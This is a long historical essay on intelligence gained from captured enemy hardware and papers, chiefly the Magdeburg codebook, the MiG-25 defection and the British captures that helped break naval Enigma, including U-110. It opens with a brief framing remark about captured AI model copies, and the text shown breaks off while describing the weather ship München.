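# Captured ships, aircraft and code machines as intelligence windfalls

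## What a capture can yield besides the hardware

When an armed force captures an enemy ship, aircraft or cipher machine intact, it also gains any codebooks, cipher settings and files aboard, and often a crew who can explain them. This information can be worth more than the hardware. Well-known cases include the German submarine U-110, which the Royal Navy boarded in 1941, the American spy ship USS Pueblo, which North Korea seized in 1968, and the American EP-3 surveillance aircraft that landed on the Chinese island of Hainan in 2001. The question of what a captor can learn, as distinct from how it can use the captured thing as a weapon, now also arises for AI copies. An AI copy is one running instance of an AI model, consisting of its weights (the numbers learned in training) and the instructions, memory and access credentials loaded with them.

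### Codes, ciphers and keys

A code replaces whole words or phrases with groups of letters or digits, and a codebook is the printed list that sender and receiver use to look them up. A cipher swaps or reorders single letters by a rule. Navies often combined the two. A clerk looked up each word in the book, then disguised the resulting groups with a cipher, so that an enemy who had only the book still couldn't read the message.

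A cipher machine enciphers messages according to a key, the changeable setting of its parts. Enigma, the rotor machine that German forces used in the Second World War, worked only if sender and receiver had identical machines in identical settings, as Germany's patent office, DPMA, explains. The German navy changed the setting at midnight every day. The rotors and plugboard leads allowed, in theory, about 159 quintillion settings, so someone who captured an Enigma without the day's key still faced a very long search.

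Signals intelligence means intercepting and analysing another side's communications and radar signals. Communications security means protecting one's own messages, including the machines and keys used to encrypt them. In *Introduction to Cryptology*, the American cryptologist William Friedman described communications security as less spectacular than signals intelligence but more vital to a nation. After a loss, those responsible for communications security replace every key or code the enemy may now hold, a step called supersession, so that the enemy can't use the lost ones to read future messages. The owner may also order a damage assessment, an official estimate of what the loss has revealed and how hard recovery will be.

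Replacing the keys is enough only if the enemy can do no harm by having the machine. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist working in France, argued that a cipher system should be designed so that its mechanism need not be secret and can fall into enemy hands without causing its users trouble. Only the key must then be kept secret, and it is easy to change.

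Kerckhoffs's rule does not cover everything a capture can yield. An enemy who takes the old key along with the machine can read any messages he recorded while that key was in force. A codebook is itself the secret, and replacing one means compiling, printing and delivering a new book to every ship. The rule also assumes a sound design, and an enemy who has the machine can examine it for flaws. Enigma had a component called the reflector, which made it impossible for the machine to encipher a letter as itself. Crypto Museum's *Probemaschine* notes that British codebreakers exploited this flaw. Kerckhoffs was also writing only about ciphers, and changing a key does nothing to protect a radar's range, a staff file or what a prisoner remembers once the enemy has captured them.

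### Five kinds of gain

The gains from a capture fall roughly into five kinds, which differ mainly in how long they stay useful and what the original owner can do about them.

1. The hardware and its performance: how far an aircraft flies, what its radar can pick up. Western engineers learned this about the Soviet MiG-25 fighter in 1976.
2. Secrets that expire, chiefly keys. The cipher table that the German navy was using in late August 1914 went out of service on 20 October, so an enemy who took it in August could have read at most eight weeks of new traffic with it.
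3. Secrets that last: designs, methods, habits. German naval operators in the First World War, confused by a change of key, often sent a message in the new key and then repeated it in the old one. An enemy who knew of the habit could exploit it at every change.
4. What the owner knows, and does not know, about the captor. In November 1914 the German naval staff wrote to its main fleet that the army had captured a French naval codebook, apparently still in force. Fleet command ordered two hundred copies of the letter for its ships, as Bird and Hines, in *In the Shadow of Ultra*, found in the German archives. Had the French or British taken one copy, they would have known to replace the code. Files that show no suspicion are useful too, because the captor can infer that its own codebreaking is still secret.
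5. People who can explain the rest. The MiG-25 came with its pilot, and Pentagon spokesmen expected to learn vital secrets from questioning him as well as from the aircraft.

The MiG-25 is a good test of what hardware alone is worth, because it arrived nearly intact and the West had been guessing about it for years. According to Facts on File's *MiG-25 Pilot Defects* (1976), Lieutenant Viktor Belenko left a training flight over eastern Siberia on 6 September 1976, evaded two Japanese fighters, overshot the runway at Hakodate in northern Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. A document in the Ford Library shows that Japan's prime minister called a complete examination natural under international practice. His government brought in American experts while it prepared to negotiate the aircraft's return.

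The CIA's director, George Bush, called the defection an "intelligence bonanza". After three weeks with the aircraft, American experts were less impressed, Time's *Bonanza or Bust* (1976) reported. They found a crude, early version of a fighter that the Soviet Union had designed some fifteen years before to shoot down an American bomber that never entered service. Time gave its maximum range as 1,200 miles, against 2,100 for the American F-4 Phantom. According to HistoryNet, its radar weighed over half a ton, ran on vacuum tubes, reached barely 56 miles and could not detect anything below 500 metres. The airframe was heavy steel. Santa Clara University's *Overestimating the Rivals* describes the episode as correcting a massive American overestimate.

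Learning that a feared aircraft cannot detect low-flying bombers is a large gain, so Time seems wrong to have treated this as a disappointment. The finding also stayed useful for years, since HistoryNet dates Soviet radar that could look down and find such targets to the 1980s. The examiners kept their measurements after handing the aircraft back. But they could not learn from an airframe what Soviet commanders intended or what they knew about American forces, or use it to read anyone's messages.

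### The cruiser Magdeburg, 1914

The German cruiser Magdeburg was a wreck by the time the Russians reached her, but the papers aboard helped shape the naval war. Just after midnight on 26 August 1914, she ran aground in fog off the Russian island of Odensholm, at the entrance to the Gulf of Finland. According to HistoryNet's history of the loss, she carried four copies of the *Signalbuch der Kaiserlichen Marine* (SKM), the German navy's main codebook. The crew burned one, a radioman threw another overboard, and a third disappeared in the scramble to abandon ship after someone lit the demolition fuses too early. A Russian boarding officer found the fourth, forgotten in a locker in the captain's cabin.

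Accounts of the find differ. jproc.ca's *German SKM Code* repeats a story that a dead signalman washed ashore with the book in his arms, and reports that the Russians recovered three copies. The British copy, number 151, more likely came from the locker, since it showed no damage.

Russia offered that copy to its ally Britain. Copying and confusion delayed it for weeks, and the escorting British cruiser did not sail from northern Russia until 30 September. Early on 13 October, a Russian officer, Count Constantine Benckendorff, and the Russian embassy's naval attaché handed the book to Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy. The US Department of Defense's *The Sting* places the book in London by about 20 September, which does not fit the sailing date.

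The SKM codebook went to a small group of language teachers and volunteers under Sir Alfred Ewing, an engineer. Before it arrived, they had not read any German naval messages. The team later became known as Room 40, after its office in the Admiralty. The book listed some 34,000 three-letter groups, such as OAX for *Oktober*. Most intercepts still came out as gibberish because the Germans had also enciphered the code groups. A substitution table replaced each letter with another, so OAX might be sent as JVM.

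Fleet Paymaster Rotter, the naval intelligence division's German expert, worked out the cipher table from a series of messages with consecutive serial numbers. He could guess the numbers, look up their groups in the codebook, and compare those groups with the letters transmitted, which revealed the table a few letters at a time. *The Sting* partly credits a second capture, the German steamer Hobart, seized near Melbourne with a merchant-shipping codebook and cipher keys. Both may have helped, though the Hobart papers reached London only at the end of October, about two weeks after Rotter started work. By early November the group was reading many German naval messages.

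On 14 December 1914 Room 40 read a signal in which Vice Admiral Franz von Hipper asked for air reconnaissance and gave his sailing time. The Admiralty placed ships across his route home from the bombardment of Scarborough and Hartlepool, and he escaped only because of mist and rain. The decoded messages had not mentioned that the entire German High Seas Fleet was also out, and it could have destroyed the squadrons the British sent. On 23 January 1915 another decoded order allowed the British to meet Hipper at the Dogger Bank the next morning and sink the cruiser Blücher. The historian Nicholas Lambert, whom Bird and Hines cite, calculates that from December 1914 to the end of the war Room 40 gave the fleet a day's notice of every German sortie but one.

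The German navy did not completely retire the codebook, the SKM, until May 1917, a delay that David Kahn, the historian of codebreaking, called "one of the greatest security failures in history". German officers had reason to worry from the start. Prince Heinrich of Prussia, who commanded in the Baltic, wrote to the fleet's commander that the Russians certainly had the ship's secret charts and probably the codebook and key as well. The navy trusted the cipher applied on top of the code to protect it, but after changing the cipher table on 20 October it waited another three months before the next change. Its officers also tended to attribute British successes to direction-finding, which uses bearings to locate a transmitter. A replacement codebook began to appear in summer 1916, but ships resisted it as too complicated.

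Room 40 started with a captured German codebook and used it to learn how the code system worked. Because it could also compare old and new messages, a new codebook then gave the Germans only limited protection. Room 40 expected to solve a new key in three or four days and reconstruct most of a new codebook within two months.

### Did the loss lead the German navy to Enigma?

German officers knew before the war ended that the British had broken some of their codes. According to Kahn in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, British memoirs of the 1920s then disclosed that the Royal Navy had read German signals through nearly the whole war, starting with the help of the Magdeburg's codebook. A secret German naval study of 1934 concluded that in 1915 the fleet had been "practically playing with an open hand".

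This embarrassment cannot have led directly to Enigma, because the dates do not fit. Taaks's *Scherbius and the Enigma* traces the machine to an order that the German War Ministry gave the engineer Arthur Scherbius in spring 1917. Scherbius wrote to the navy about it on 15 April 1918 and demonstrated it on 10 May. His prototype had two rotors with 25 contacts each, which gave 625 substitution alphabets. The naval command accepted the principle as secure and asked for ten interchangeable rotors, which would have given about 95 trillion. In tests with seven, the electrical contacts were too unreliable, so Scherbius had to fall back on three or four. These gave 15,625 or 390,625 alphabets, too few to satisfy the military.

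The navy wanted a cipher machine during the war, years before the memoirs. In 1920 it was still pressing for one of Scherbius's improvements to be kept secret, but it had no money to pay him. It came back in 1924. Taaks writes that it urgently needed machines and the printing version still did not work, so it decided to test the simpler model, which showed its output on lamps. Crypto Museum dates the order for ten prototypes to December 1924 and a further order for fifty to January 1926.

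The memoirs may have helped to release the money. Churchill's came out in 1923, so the timing is possible, but nothing else supports the idea. Bird and Hines put the navy's adoption of Enigma in the early 1920s, before the mid-decade leaks that they regard as the Germans' first concrete proof of how easily the British had read their codes.

There is a stronger case that a different disclosure led the German army to strengthen Enigma. In 1925 Admiral Reginald Hall, Britain's wartime director of naval intelligence, let an American lawyer, Amos Peaslee, search more than 10,000 Room 40 decrypts and copy 264 for a sabotage claim against Germany. *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), a study by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, reports that Peaslee began filing the decrypts in March 1927. It adds that on 28 March, two weeks after the first filing, German army cryptologists held a hurried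 meeting with Enigma's manufacturer to add variable wiring, the origin of the plugboard, and that a secret contract followed on 2 May.

NSA treats the disclosure as the cause. The timing suggests this, but the same study records that the manufacturer had applied for a patent on variable plugging in August 1926, seven months before the filing. The decrypts can therefore explain the army's haste and secrecy better than they can explain the idea of variable plugging. NSA found no sign of similar alarm in the navy, which did not adopt the plugboard machine until 1934.

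## Naval Enigma before May 1941 and why captured papers mattered

By the summer of 1940 British codebreakers were reading much of the German air force's Enigma traffic but almost none of the navy's, although both services used the same basic machine. They worked at Bletchley Park, a country house outside London, for the Government Code and Cypher School, the successor to Room 40. Hut 8, under the mathematician Alan Turing, tried to find the naval keys. Hut 4, under Frank Birch, who had served in Room 40, interpreted the messages. Their main target was Dolphin, the British name for the home-waters cipher, which U-boats in the Atlantic also used. Copeland, in *Enigma*, attributes the difficulty mainly to how German naval operators told receivers where to set the rotors for each message.

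### Setting up a naval message

Pressing a key on an Enigma sent current through a plugboard, through three rotors to the reflector and back by another path, and lit a lamp under the enciphered letter. The right-hand rotor turned one step at every key press, so typing the same letter again usually gave a different result. At a certain point in each full turn, a notch on the right-hand rotor's ring caused the middle rotor to move one step, and the middle rotor moved the left-hand one in the same way. If O came out as Q at a given setting, Q came out as O, so a receiver with the same setting could type in the cipher text and read the message.

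The daily key had four parts:

1. Rotor order. The navy issued eight rotors, and any three could go into the machine in any sequence, which gave 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 orders. The army and air force had five rotors and 60 orders.
2. Ring settings. Each rotor had a lettered ring that the user could turn around the wired core and fix in one of 26 places, so three rotors gave 17,576 combinations.
3. Plugboard. Ten leads swapped ten pairs of letters, in one of about 150 trillion ways.
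4. Basic position. These three letters showed where to put the rotors while working out the starting position of a message.

The navy chose from eight rotors instead of five, which gave its Enigma 5.6 times the usual 159 quintillion settings. The rotor and ring settings normally stayed the same for two days, while the rest of the key changed daily. *Enigma Message Procedures Used by the Heer, Luftwaffe and Kriegsmarine* (Rijmenants, 2010) describes separate printed sheets for these two halves of the key. Only an officer could set the rotors and rings.

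Every message also needed its own starting position. If all of a day's messages had begun at the same position, their first letters would have formed a simple substitution cipher, their second letters another, and so on. Codebreakers can solve these easily. Army and air force operators made up their own starting positions, and some lazily left the rotors at or near where the last message had ended. This helped Bletchley to read air force messages from 20 May 1940.

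The navy had taken this choice away from its operators in 1937. Erskine, in *The Kenngruppenbuch Indicator System Used with the Main Wartime Naval Enigma Ciphers*, sets out the procedure with an example:

1. The operator opened the indicator book, which listed all 17,576 three-letter groups in random order. From the columns reserved for his cipher he took one group, say HYU, to show the receiver which cipher he was using.
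2. He took a second group, say VFN, from any column.
3. He wrote one above the other and added a random letter at the start of the first and the end of the second, which gave XHYU over VFNK.
4. He read off the vertical pairs, XV, HF, YN and UK, and replaced each one from a bigram table. They became BM, OG, PY and UD, so the indicator he would transmit was BMOG PYUD.
5. He set the rotors to the day's basic position, say GRD, typed VFN and got SPL.
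6. He set the rotors to SPL and enciphered the message, then sent it with BMOG PYUD at both ends.

The receiver reversed these steps. A set contained nine bigram tables, each with a substitute for all 676 possible pairs of letters, and operators checked a calendar to see which table to use each day. The tables worked in both directions, so if XV became BM, BM became XV. Crypto Museum's *Bigram tables* notes that the navy printed them in red ink that ran at the slightest touch of water. The tables would therefore normally be lost when a U-boat sank.

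### Why the wiring was not enough

Bletchley had most of the machine before the war began, because Polish codebreakers gave the British a replica Enigma and rotors I to V in August 1939. One of them, Marian Rejewski, had worked out the wiring mathematically. Erskine, in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, reports that the British recovered rotors VI and VII from the crew of the submarine U-33 on 12 February 1940 and captured rotor VIII that August. Nobody now knows where or how they got rotor VIII, and Erskine (2008), in *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park*, reports that no public archive holds a primary source on it. The rotors stayed useful because the German navy could not have rewired them without recalling every machine. But even with all eight, Hut 8 "still could not break naval Enigma".

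Turing had also worked out the indicator procedure by the end of 1939. He started from about 100 messages sent in the first week of May 1937, when the procedure was new. The Poles had already found the starting positions for these messages because of a German mistake, as Sale explains in *Bigrams, Trigrams and Naval Enigma*. A torpedo boat had not received the new instructions, so the Germans told her, in another cipher that the Poles could read, to keep using the old method. Two or three of her messages were enough to reveal the basic position.

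So by August 1940 Hut 8 knew both the machine and the procedure but lacked the current bigram tables and the daily keys. Kerckhoffs thought a good cipher should leave an enemy in roughly this position.

The other way to break naval Enigma was with the bombe, an electromechanical machine that Turing designed after an earlier Polish one. It needed a crib, a stretch of plain text that the codebreakers believed corresponded to a given piece of cipher text. For each rotor order, the bombe ran through the rotor positions and stopped wherever the crib and the cipher text could match, and someone then tested the stops by hand. But good cribs came from reading earlier messages, and Hut 8 had read hardly any. Hut 4's supposedly certain cribs became a standing joke among the codebreakers. In August 1940 Birch believed that his cribs were 90% certain and that Turing and his colleague Peter Twinn were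 wasting them. He thought the two men brilliant but "not practical". Erskine sides with Turing. The cribs that Birch wanted them to use left 100,000 possible answers, which would have taken at least eight months to test even with enough bombes and staff.

Even with a correct crib, Bletchley still had to find the rotor order. In June 1941 it had five bombes, of which Hut 8 could generally use one. A bombe managed about 50 runs a day, and each run tested one order, so testing all 336 took about 6.7 days. A full search on a wrong crib would have wasted that time. Testing every order within 24 hours could have taken seven bombes. The German navy changed the rotor order every two days, so a single bombe testing all of them would have fallen further behind with each change.

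### Banburismus

Turing's solution was to work out most of the rotor order by hand before anyone started the bombe. He thought of the method on the night in 1939 when he solved the indicator procedure, though he wasn't sure it would work in practice. It became known as Banburismus because its printed sheets came from the town of Banbury.

Two operators who type the same letter at the same rotor position on the same day get the same cipher letter. Some letters are much more common than others in any language, so two messages that passed through the same rotor positions, when lined up correctly, match more often than they would by chance. Sale shows this with two short English texts enciphered from the starting positions BUC and BUL, which are nine steps apart. He slides one cipher text along the other and counts matching letters at each offset from 0 to 11. Chance alone would produce about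 two matches at each offset, but he finds nine at an offset of nine and three or fewer at every other offset.

Hut 8 picked its pairs of messages by their indicators. If two operators chose YLA and YLO from the indicator book and typed them at the same basic position, their starting positions differed only in the third letter. Their messages therefore began at most 25 steps apart. But the operators transmitted only the letter pairs that replaced YLA and YLO, so without the current bigram tables Hut 8 could not tell which messages belonged together.

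Clerks punched each message as holes in a long sheet printed with columns of alphabets. They then laid one sheet over another, and light shone through wherever the letters matched, according to Google Arts & Culture's description of two torn sheets found in the roof of another Bletchley hut. They compared each pair at every offset from −25 to +25.

Clifford (1943), in *Home Waters Enigma*, a report by an American naval officer at Bletchley, shows the scoring on a real day's traffic. The codebreakers measured evidence in half-decibans:

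score = 20 × log₁₀ (odds that the alignment is right after counting ÷ odds before counting)

Because the scores are logarithms, the codebreakers could add evidence from separate counts. One pair of messages, MWG and MWF, overlapped by 99 letters and shared a run of four letters, a run of three and seven single letters. After allowing for dummy traffic, Clifford scored the alignment at 57 half-decibans. He subtracted 27 because any one alignment had only a 1 in 26 chance of being right beforehand. That left 30 half-decibans, or odds of about 30 to 1 that the alignment was right.

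Each good match gave the distance between two starting positions, such as the nine steps from C to L in Sale's example. With enough distances, the codebreakers could work out how the machine enciphered all 26 letters at the third step from the basic position. It helped that letters swap in pairs and that no letter stands for itself. Clifford had two possible solutions for the day, added up the evidence for each, and found one about 10²⁵ times more probable than the other.

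Hut 8 could then use the notches to identify the right-hand rotor. Rotors I to V each moved the next rotor at a different letter, which Sale regards as a German mistake. The navy's own rotors, VI to VIII, all did so at the same two letters, so Hut 8 could not tell them apart in this way. If two messages lined up across a stretch of the alphabet without the middle rotor having moved, no rotor with a notch in that stretch could be in the right-hand slot. Hut 8 used messages that shared only the first letter of the group to identify the middle rotor.

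According to Erskine, Banburismus cut the 336 possible rotor orders to between three and 60. The minimum of three probably comes from a German rule that every order had to include one of rotors VI to VIII. If the right-hand and middle rotors both came from the first five, the left-hand rotor had to be VI, VII or VIII. At 50 runs a day, a bombe could test three orders in about an hour and a half and 60 in 29 hours.

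The method also needed a lot of traffic. Hut 8 wanted 400 messages a day, and with 300 some of the work became much harder, because the number of useful pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of messages. If operators chose their groups at random, 300 messages would contain about 66 pairs with the same first two letters, and 400 would contain about 118. Dummy messages distorted the counts because, after 30 to 60 letters of ordinary words, they continued with strings of consonants. Hut 8 needed to read about a month of traffic to learn how to allow for the dummies.

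Banburismus later let Hut 8 manage without captured keys, and Hut 8 used it until September 1943, by which time there were enough bombes to try all 336 orders. But in 1940 Hut 8 had neither the tables nor the month of traffic, and the quickest way to get them was from a German ship.

### Schiff 26 and Operation Ruthless

On 26 April 1940 the destroyer HMS Griffin captured Schiff 26, an armed German trawler disguised as a Dutch vessel, off Norway. (Sale names the destroyer as HMS Arrow.) A loose scrap of paper, overlooked at first, gave the plugboard connections and basic positions for 23 and 24 April. A log gave the plain text of signals for 25 and 26 April, which made excellent cribs. The papers also described the indicator procedure and confirmed what Turing had deduced.

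Hut 8 used this material to read six days of traffic, from 22 to 27 April, but the messages were weeks old by the time it solved them. It solved the first of the six days on 11 May, and solving 26 April took a fortnight's work with the first bombe.

The trawler may have carried much more, but sailors seem to have looted her before naval intelligence could search her properly. Most of the men at Scapa Flow, the navy's base in Orkney, also heard about the capture, which should have stayed secret. A naval inquiry called the officer who reported the looting "overwrought", which Erskine considers unwarranted. Birch wrote after the war that without the looting Hut 8 might have read naval Enigma continuously from May 1940, "a whole year earlier" than it did. Erskine calls this speculative but reasonable.

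Birch's estimate looks optimistic. Nobody knows what the looters took. New bigram tables came into force on 1 July 1940, so a set from the trawler would have been usable for about nine weeks, unless the next set was also aboard. After that, Hut 8 would have had to rebuild the new tables with a single bombe, few cribs and, until August, no rotor VIII.

Hut 8 recovered as much as it could of one table, which the Germans had used on both 26 and 27 April, and tried Banburismus on other days with the same table. The most promising was 8 May, which Hugh Foss broke in November after others had given up. The first attempt to run his results on the bombe produced 256 stops, all of them wrong, and the bombe staff had to add a special circuit before it found the answer. Reading one day's messages six months late did not help the fleet, but it showed that Banburismus could work.

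Meanwhile the British looked for ways to capture more papers. Divers failed to recover any from U-13, which had sunk off Lowestoft. Ian Fleming, an assistant to the director of naval intelligence, proposed what became Operation Ruthless. An armed crew would crash-land a captured Heinkel bomber in the Channel, wait for a German rescue vessel, overpower the men aboard and take their documents.

The navy called the operation off in October 1940. In a letter of 20 October that Copeland quotes, Birch wrote that Turing and Twinn had come to see him "like undertakers cheated of a nice corpse". They told him they had very little hope of reading current messages for months, if ever, without a capture, but were fairly sure that with one they could read them day to day after an initial delay. Erskine is glad nobody tried the plan, since it had almost no chance of success and might have led the Germans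 to make Enigma more secure.

Birch's letter is some of the best evidence that captured papers mattered, because he wrote it before anyone knew what a good capture would achieve. Much of the other evidence comes from later histories. Mahon, who worked in Hut 8 and wrote its history in 1945, had first-hand knowledge only from October 1941 and relied mainly on Turing for the earlier years. He credits Birch with the Ruthless plan.

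### Krebs and the EINS method

On 4 March 1941, during a commando raid on the Lofoten Islands in northern Norway, the destroyer HMS Somali opened fire on the armed trawler Krebs. The raid's planners had hoped for a capture, and a boarding party took the Dolphin keys for all of February.

Those keys had expired four days before, but they were still useful because the British had recorded February's traffic. The boarding party had not found the bigram tables, which had been introduced the previous July and were still in force. The old keys allowed Hut 8 to rebuild them.

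The keys supplied each day's rotor order, ring settings, plugboard connections and basic position. They did not supply the starting position of any individual message, because the indicator still concealed it. Hut 8 got around this with the word EINS, German for "one". It was the commonest four-letter word in naval Enigma messages, and about 90% of the genuine ones contained it. Erskine gives an example:

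1. Using the day's rotor order and plugboard connections, the codebreakers enciphered EINS at all 16,900 rotor positions and listed the results. At position UCL, for instance, it came out as XIDP.
2. They searched the day's messages for any group on the list and found XIDP in one of them.
3. They set an Enigma to UCL and typed in the cipher text from XIDP onwards. If EINS VIER ("one four") came out, they had the right position. If they got something like EINS XGWU, the match was a coincidence.

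About one match in four was genuine, roughly as expected, since a 150-letter message would contain about five groups from the list by chance. The list has 16,900 positions rather than 17,576 because the middle rotor's irregular stepping skips the rest. Sale gives 105,000 positions for an earlier list that the codebreakers compiled by hand, which fits the six rotor orders possible on the 1938 machine.

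Once the codebreakers knew the rotor position at EINS, they could count back to the position at the start of the message. Typing that starting position into an Enigma set to the day's basic position gave them the group that the German operator had taken from the indicator book. In the earlier example, SPL would become VFN again. They could then compare VFN with the transmitted indicator, BMOG PYUD, and derive up to three entries in that day's bigram table.

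Together the nine tables held about 3,000 two-way entries, so Hut 8 needed at least a thousand solved messages, from days that covered all nine tables. This is probably why Hut 8 succeeded with the Krebs papers after failing with those from Schiff 26. The six days in April 1940 could have used at most five of the tables then in force, because two of the days shared a table. With the Krebs papers, Hut 8 had a full month of keys, and it used the EINS method on messages from both February and March.

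With the tables rebuilt, Banburismus became practical. Sale reports that Hut 8 eventually broke the traffic for every day in April and May 1941 except 6 May. The work was slow, and by 10 May Hut 8 had solved only nine of April's daily keys. According to Erskine, few if any of the decrypts from February and April reached the Admiralty in time to be useful at sea. To read messages on the day the Germans sent them, Hut 8 needed keys that had not yet come into force. It got them in May from the weather ship München and from U-110.

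## What the British took from U-110 and what it let them read

Hut 8 received two copies of the June 1941 Dolphin keys, one from the weather ship München on 10 May and one from the submarine U-110 on 13 May. U-110 became by far the more famous capture, partly because her boarding party also took an Enigma machine. Balme, who led the boarding party, credits that machine in *Operation Primrose* (1993) with saving Britain from losing the Battle of the Atlantic in 1941, but Bletchley's records don't support this. Hut 8 already knew the machine and had the June keys from München. U-110 added a set of less famous papers, chiefly the officers' keys, the indicator book and the U-boats' short-signal book.

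### The boarding, 9 May 1941

On 9 May convoy OB 318 was steaming west at 8 knots, south-west of Iceland. Two days earlier the submarine U-94 had sunk two of its 38 ships. At about 12.01 U-110 torpedoed the Esmond and the Bengore Head. The corvette HMS Aubrietia found the submarine and dropped ten depth charges, and U-110 surfaced at about 12.37. According to the naval report *U-Boat Attacks on Convoy O.B.318* (1941), the destroyer HMS Broadway set off to ram U-110 but instead dropped two depth charges beneath her, in the hope that the crew would leave before they could scuttle her. The crew jumped into the sea under fire.

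Commander Joe Baker-Cresswell, who led the escort from the destroyer HMS Bulldog, decided to board U-110. In a letter to Balme at Christmas 1988, he recalled exclaiming on the bridge, "By God! We'll do a Magdeburg!"

*Boarding Primrose* (Balme, 1941), written two days later, is the best account of what followed. Balme left Bulldog at 12.45 with eight men in a rowing boat. Both conning-tower hatches were shut. Below them, the control room was empty, with the lights on and books scattered about. The submarine might sink at any moment, so his men formed a chain and passed up every book that wasn't obviously light reading. In the wireless office, the telegraphist found a coding machine that looked like a typewriter, still plugged in. He pressed some keys, found the results peculiar and sent it up the hatch.

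Apparently nobody had tried to destroy anything. Balme thought the crew had been certain the boat would sink at once, and the prisoners had no idea anyone had boarded her. *Report of Attack on U.110* adds that Broadway's two charges may have hurried the crew off, as intended. Balme was still puzzled that men escaping a sinking submarine had closed both hatches behind them.

### Why U-110 sank

Bulldog took U-110 in tow, but the U-boat sank at 11.00 the next morning. The officers who went aboard described a boat that was slowly flooding, though some later accounts say the British sank her on purpose, or let her go, to keep the capture secret. The motive is believable, since a captured U-boat in harbour would have been hard to hide. The historian Ronald Lewin, whom Balme quotes, called the sinking "perhaps" fortunate.

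Bulldog's engineer officer found U-110's pressure hull intact and hardly any water in the bilges. In HMS Bulldog's *Operation "Primrose"* (1941), he also reported that she was down by the stern and listing about 15 degrees to port, and that he could hear bubbling outside the hull beside the motor room. He suspected a leak in a ballast tank, but considered her seaworthy provided that the tank was not too large and was not filling quickly. By the time he left, she seemed a little lower by the stern. Balme, who was aboard for about five hours, noticed the same slow settling and also suspected a port ballast tank.

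Both men wrote on 11 May, knowing that she had sunk, so hindsight may have sharpened their memories. However, the engineer also mentioned a signal, sent to Bulldog while he was still aboard U-110, that she was settling. Their superiors treated the sinking as a loss too. On 18 June the commander-in-chief wrote to the Admiralty, in Western Approaches' *Operation Primrose* (1941), that the "subsequent foundering of U.110" in no way lessened Bulldog's achievement. He was writing to people entitled to know about the capture, so he had little reason to invent an accident. IWM (2003), the Imperial War Museum's catalogue entry for a Bulldog seaman's private diary of the voyage, also records that she sank after Bulldog took her in tow. Some officers may have been relieved, but the evidence that she foundered is strong.

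### The papers, item by item

Bulldog reached Scapa Flow on the evening of 12 May. According to 3rd Escort Group (1941), Lieutenant Allon Bacon of naval intelligence examined the papers, took them ashore to photograph and flew to London with the most important ones the next day. Those papers were at Bletchley by that night.

In June 1944 Birch listed nearly all the important Enigma documents the British had captured, and Erskine published his list with notes. The table shows the entries for U-110.

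| Paper | What it contained | Did Bletchley already have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General keys, April | The daily Dolphin keys for the month | Nine days out of 30 |
| Officer keys, April | Plugboard settings for officer-only messages | No |
| General keys, June | The daily Dolphin keys for the month | Yes, from München |
| Officer keys, June | Plugboard settings for officer-only messages | No |
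| Indicator book | All 17,576 three-letter groups, in the printed order | Birch lists no earlier copy |
| Bach bigram tables | The nine tables in force since 1 July 1940 | Yes, rebuilt with the Krebs keys |
| U-boat short-signal book | Code groups for brief reports, with two tables of settings | Birch lists no earlier copy |
| Radio signal table, 1939 | Keys for a class of signals that Bletchley called E Bar | Birch lists no earlier copy |
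| Machine instructions | General rules, and procedures for officer and staff messages | In part |
| Code-word instructions | How to alter the Dolphin keys after a suspected loss | Birch lists no earlier copy |

The list has no general keys for May, the month in which the British captured the boat. The radio operator may have had that sheet on him when he jumped, but this is a guess. Hut 8 got keys for an earlier month and a later one, so the capture gave it no immediate access to current traffic.

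The captured April key sheet let Hut 8 read the whole month, not just the nine days it had already solved. The messages were then between two and six weeks old, so the Admiralty could learn little from them about where any U-boat was. They were more useful to the codebreakers, who learned what German operators typically wrote and could guess better cribs. Hut 8 also gained another complete month of traffic in which to study dummy messages, although the Krebs keys had already supplied February.

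The Germans enciphered officers' messages twice. An officer first enciphered the text using the day's ordinary rotor order and ring settings but a different plugboard setting from a monthly officers' list. A rating then enciphered the result with the ordinary daily key. Someone who held only the general keys could remove the outer layer but still had to work out the officer's plugboard setting. Later in the war Hut 8 often did this by its own methods, but frequently a week or more late. On 14 May, the day after U-110's papers arrived, Hut 8 sent the Admiralty the text of an officers' message of 21 April, probably the first it deciphered with the captured April list. The June list was more useful because it let Hut 8 read officers' messages as the Germans sent them.

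U-110 also carried the instructions for staff messages, which used their own settings, but Birch lists no staff keys. Hut 8 solved only one staff key during the war.

The Bach bigram tables largely duplicated what Hut 8 had already reconstructed, though a complete printed set would at least have let it check its work. They went out of force on 15 June, 33 days after they reached Bletchley. The indicator book stayed in use until the German navy replaced it at the end of November, and Erskine judged that it greatly helped the development of Banburismus.

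The book should also have made it easier to rebuild the tables when they changed. In the earlier example, where the operator wrote XHYU over VFNK, Hut 8 could recover VFN by solving the message and working backwards. This gave it one letter in each of three pairs. The other letters in those pairs came mostly from HYU, the group that showed which cipher he was using. The book listed the columns reserved for each cipher (in late 1940 Dolphin had columns 361 to 390, among others), so Hut 8 could rule out any group outside that cipher's columns.

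The British took U-110's short-signal book, which U-boats used to keep their reports brief so that British direction-finding stations had less chance to take a bearing. The operator looked up standard phrases, such as those for sighting a convoy, and enciphered the resulting code groups on Enigma. A codebreaker who solved the Enigma layer without the book would have found only those groups. U-110's copy came with two tables, Bremen and Dresden, which gave the special rotor settings for short signals, so Hut 8 received what it needed for both layers. Birch noted beside the book's entry, "With this we began to read the U-Boat short signals".

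The code-word instructions covered what operators should do if the navy feared that an enemy had its keys. They helped Hut 8 later, when the navy used the procedure.

Birch's list leaves out papers unrelated to Enigma, some of which were also useful. Balme wrote in 1993 that the charts showed German minefields, the swept channels through them and the grid that U-boats used to report positions. The engineer officer had noticed heavily marked charts at the time and had them passed up. Baker-Cresswell studied U-110's own track for the days before the attack. The U-boat had shadowed the convoy from about 15 miles away, lost it for part of a night and found it again the next morning despite its changes of course. He concluded that no convoy at 8 knots could shake off a determined U-boat commander in the conditions at the time. Western Approaches thought this "too sweeping", but the track was still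 rare evidence of how a pursuit looked from the U-boat's side.

### What München had already supplied

Harry Hinsley, who analysed German naval traffic at Bletchley, had noticed in April that German weather ships, which were lone trawlers with little protection, carried the same Enigma keys as U-boats. He reasoned that a crew under attack would probably throw the current keys overboard but might overlook the next month's, locked in a safe. In early May the navy sent a force of cruisers and destroyers after the weather ship München, in an operation that Hut 4 helped to plan.

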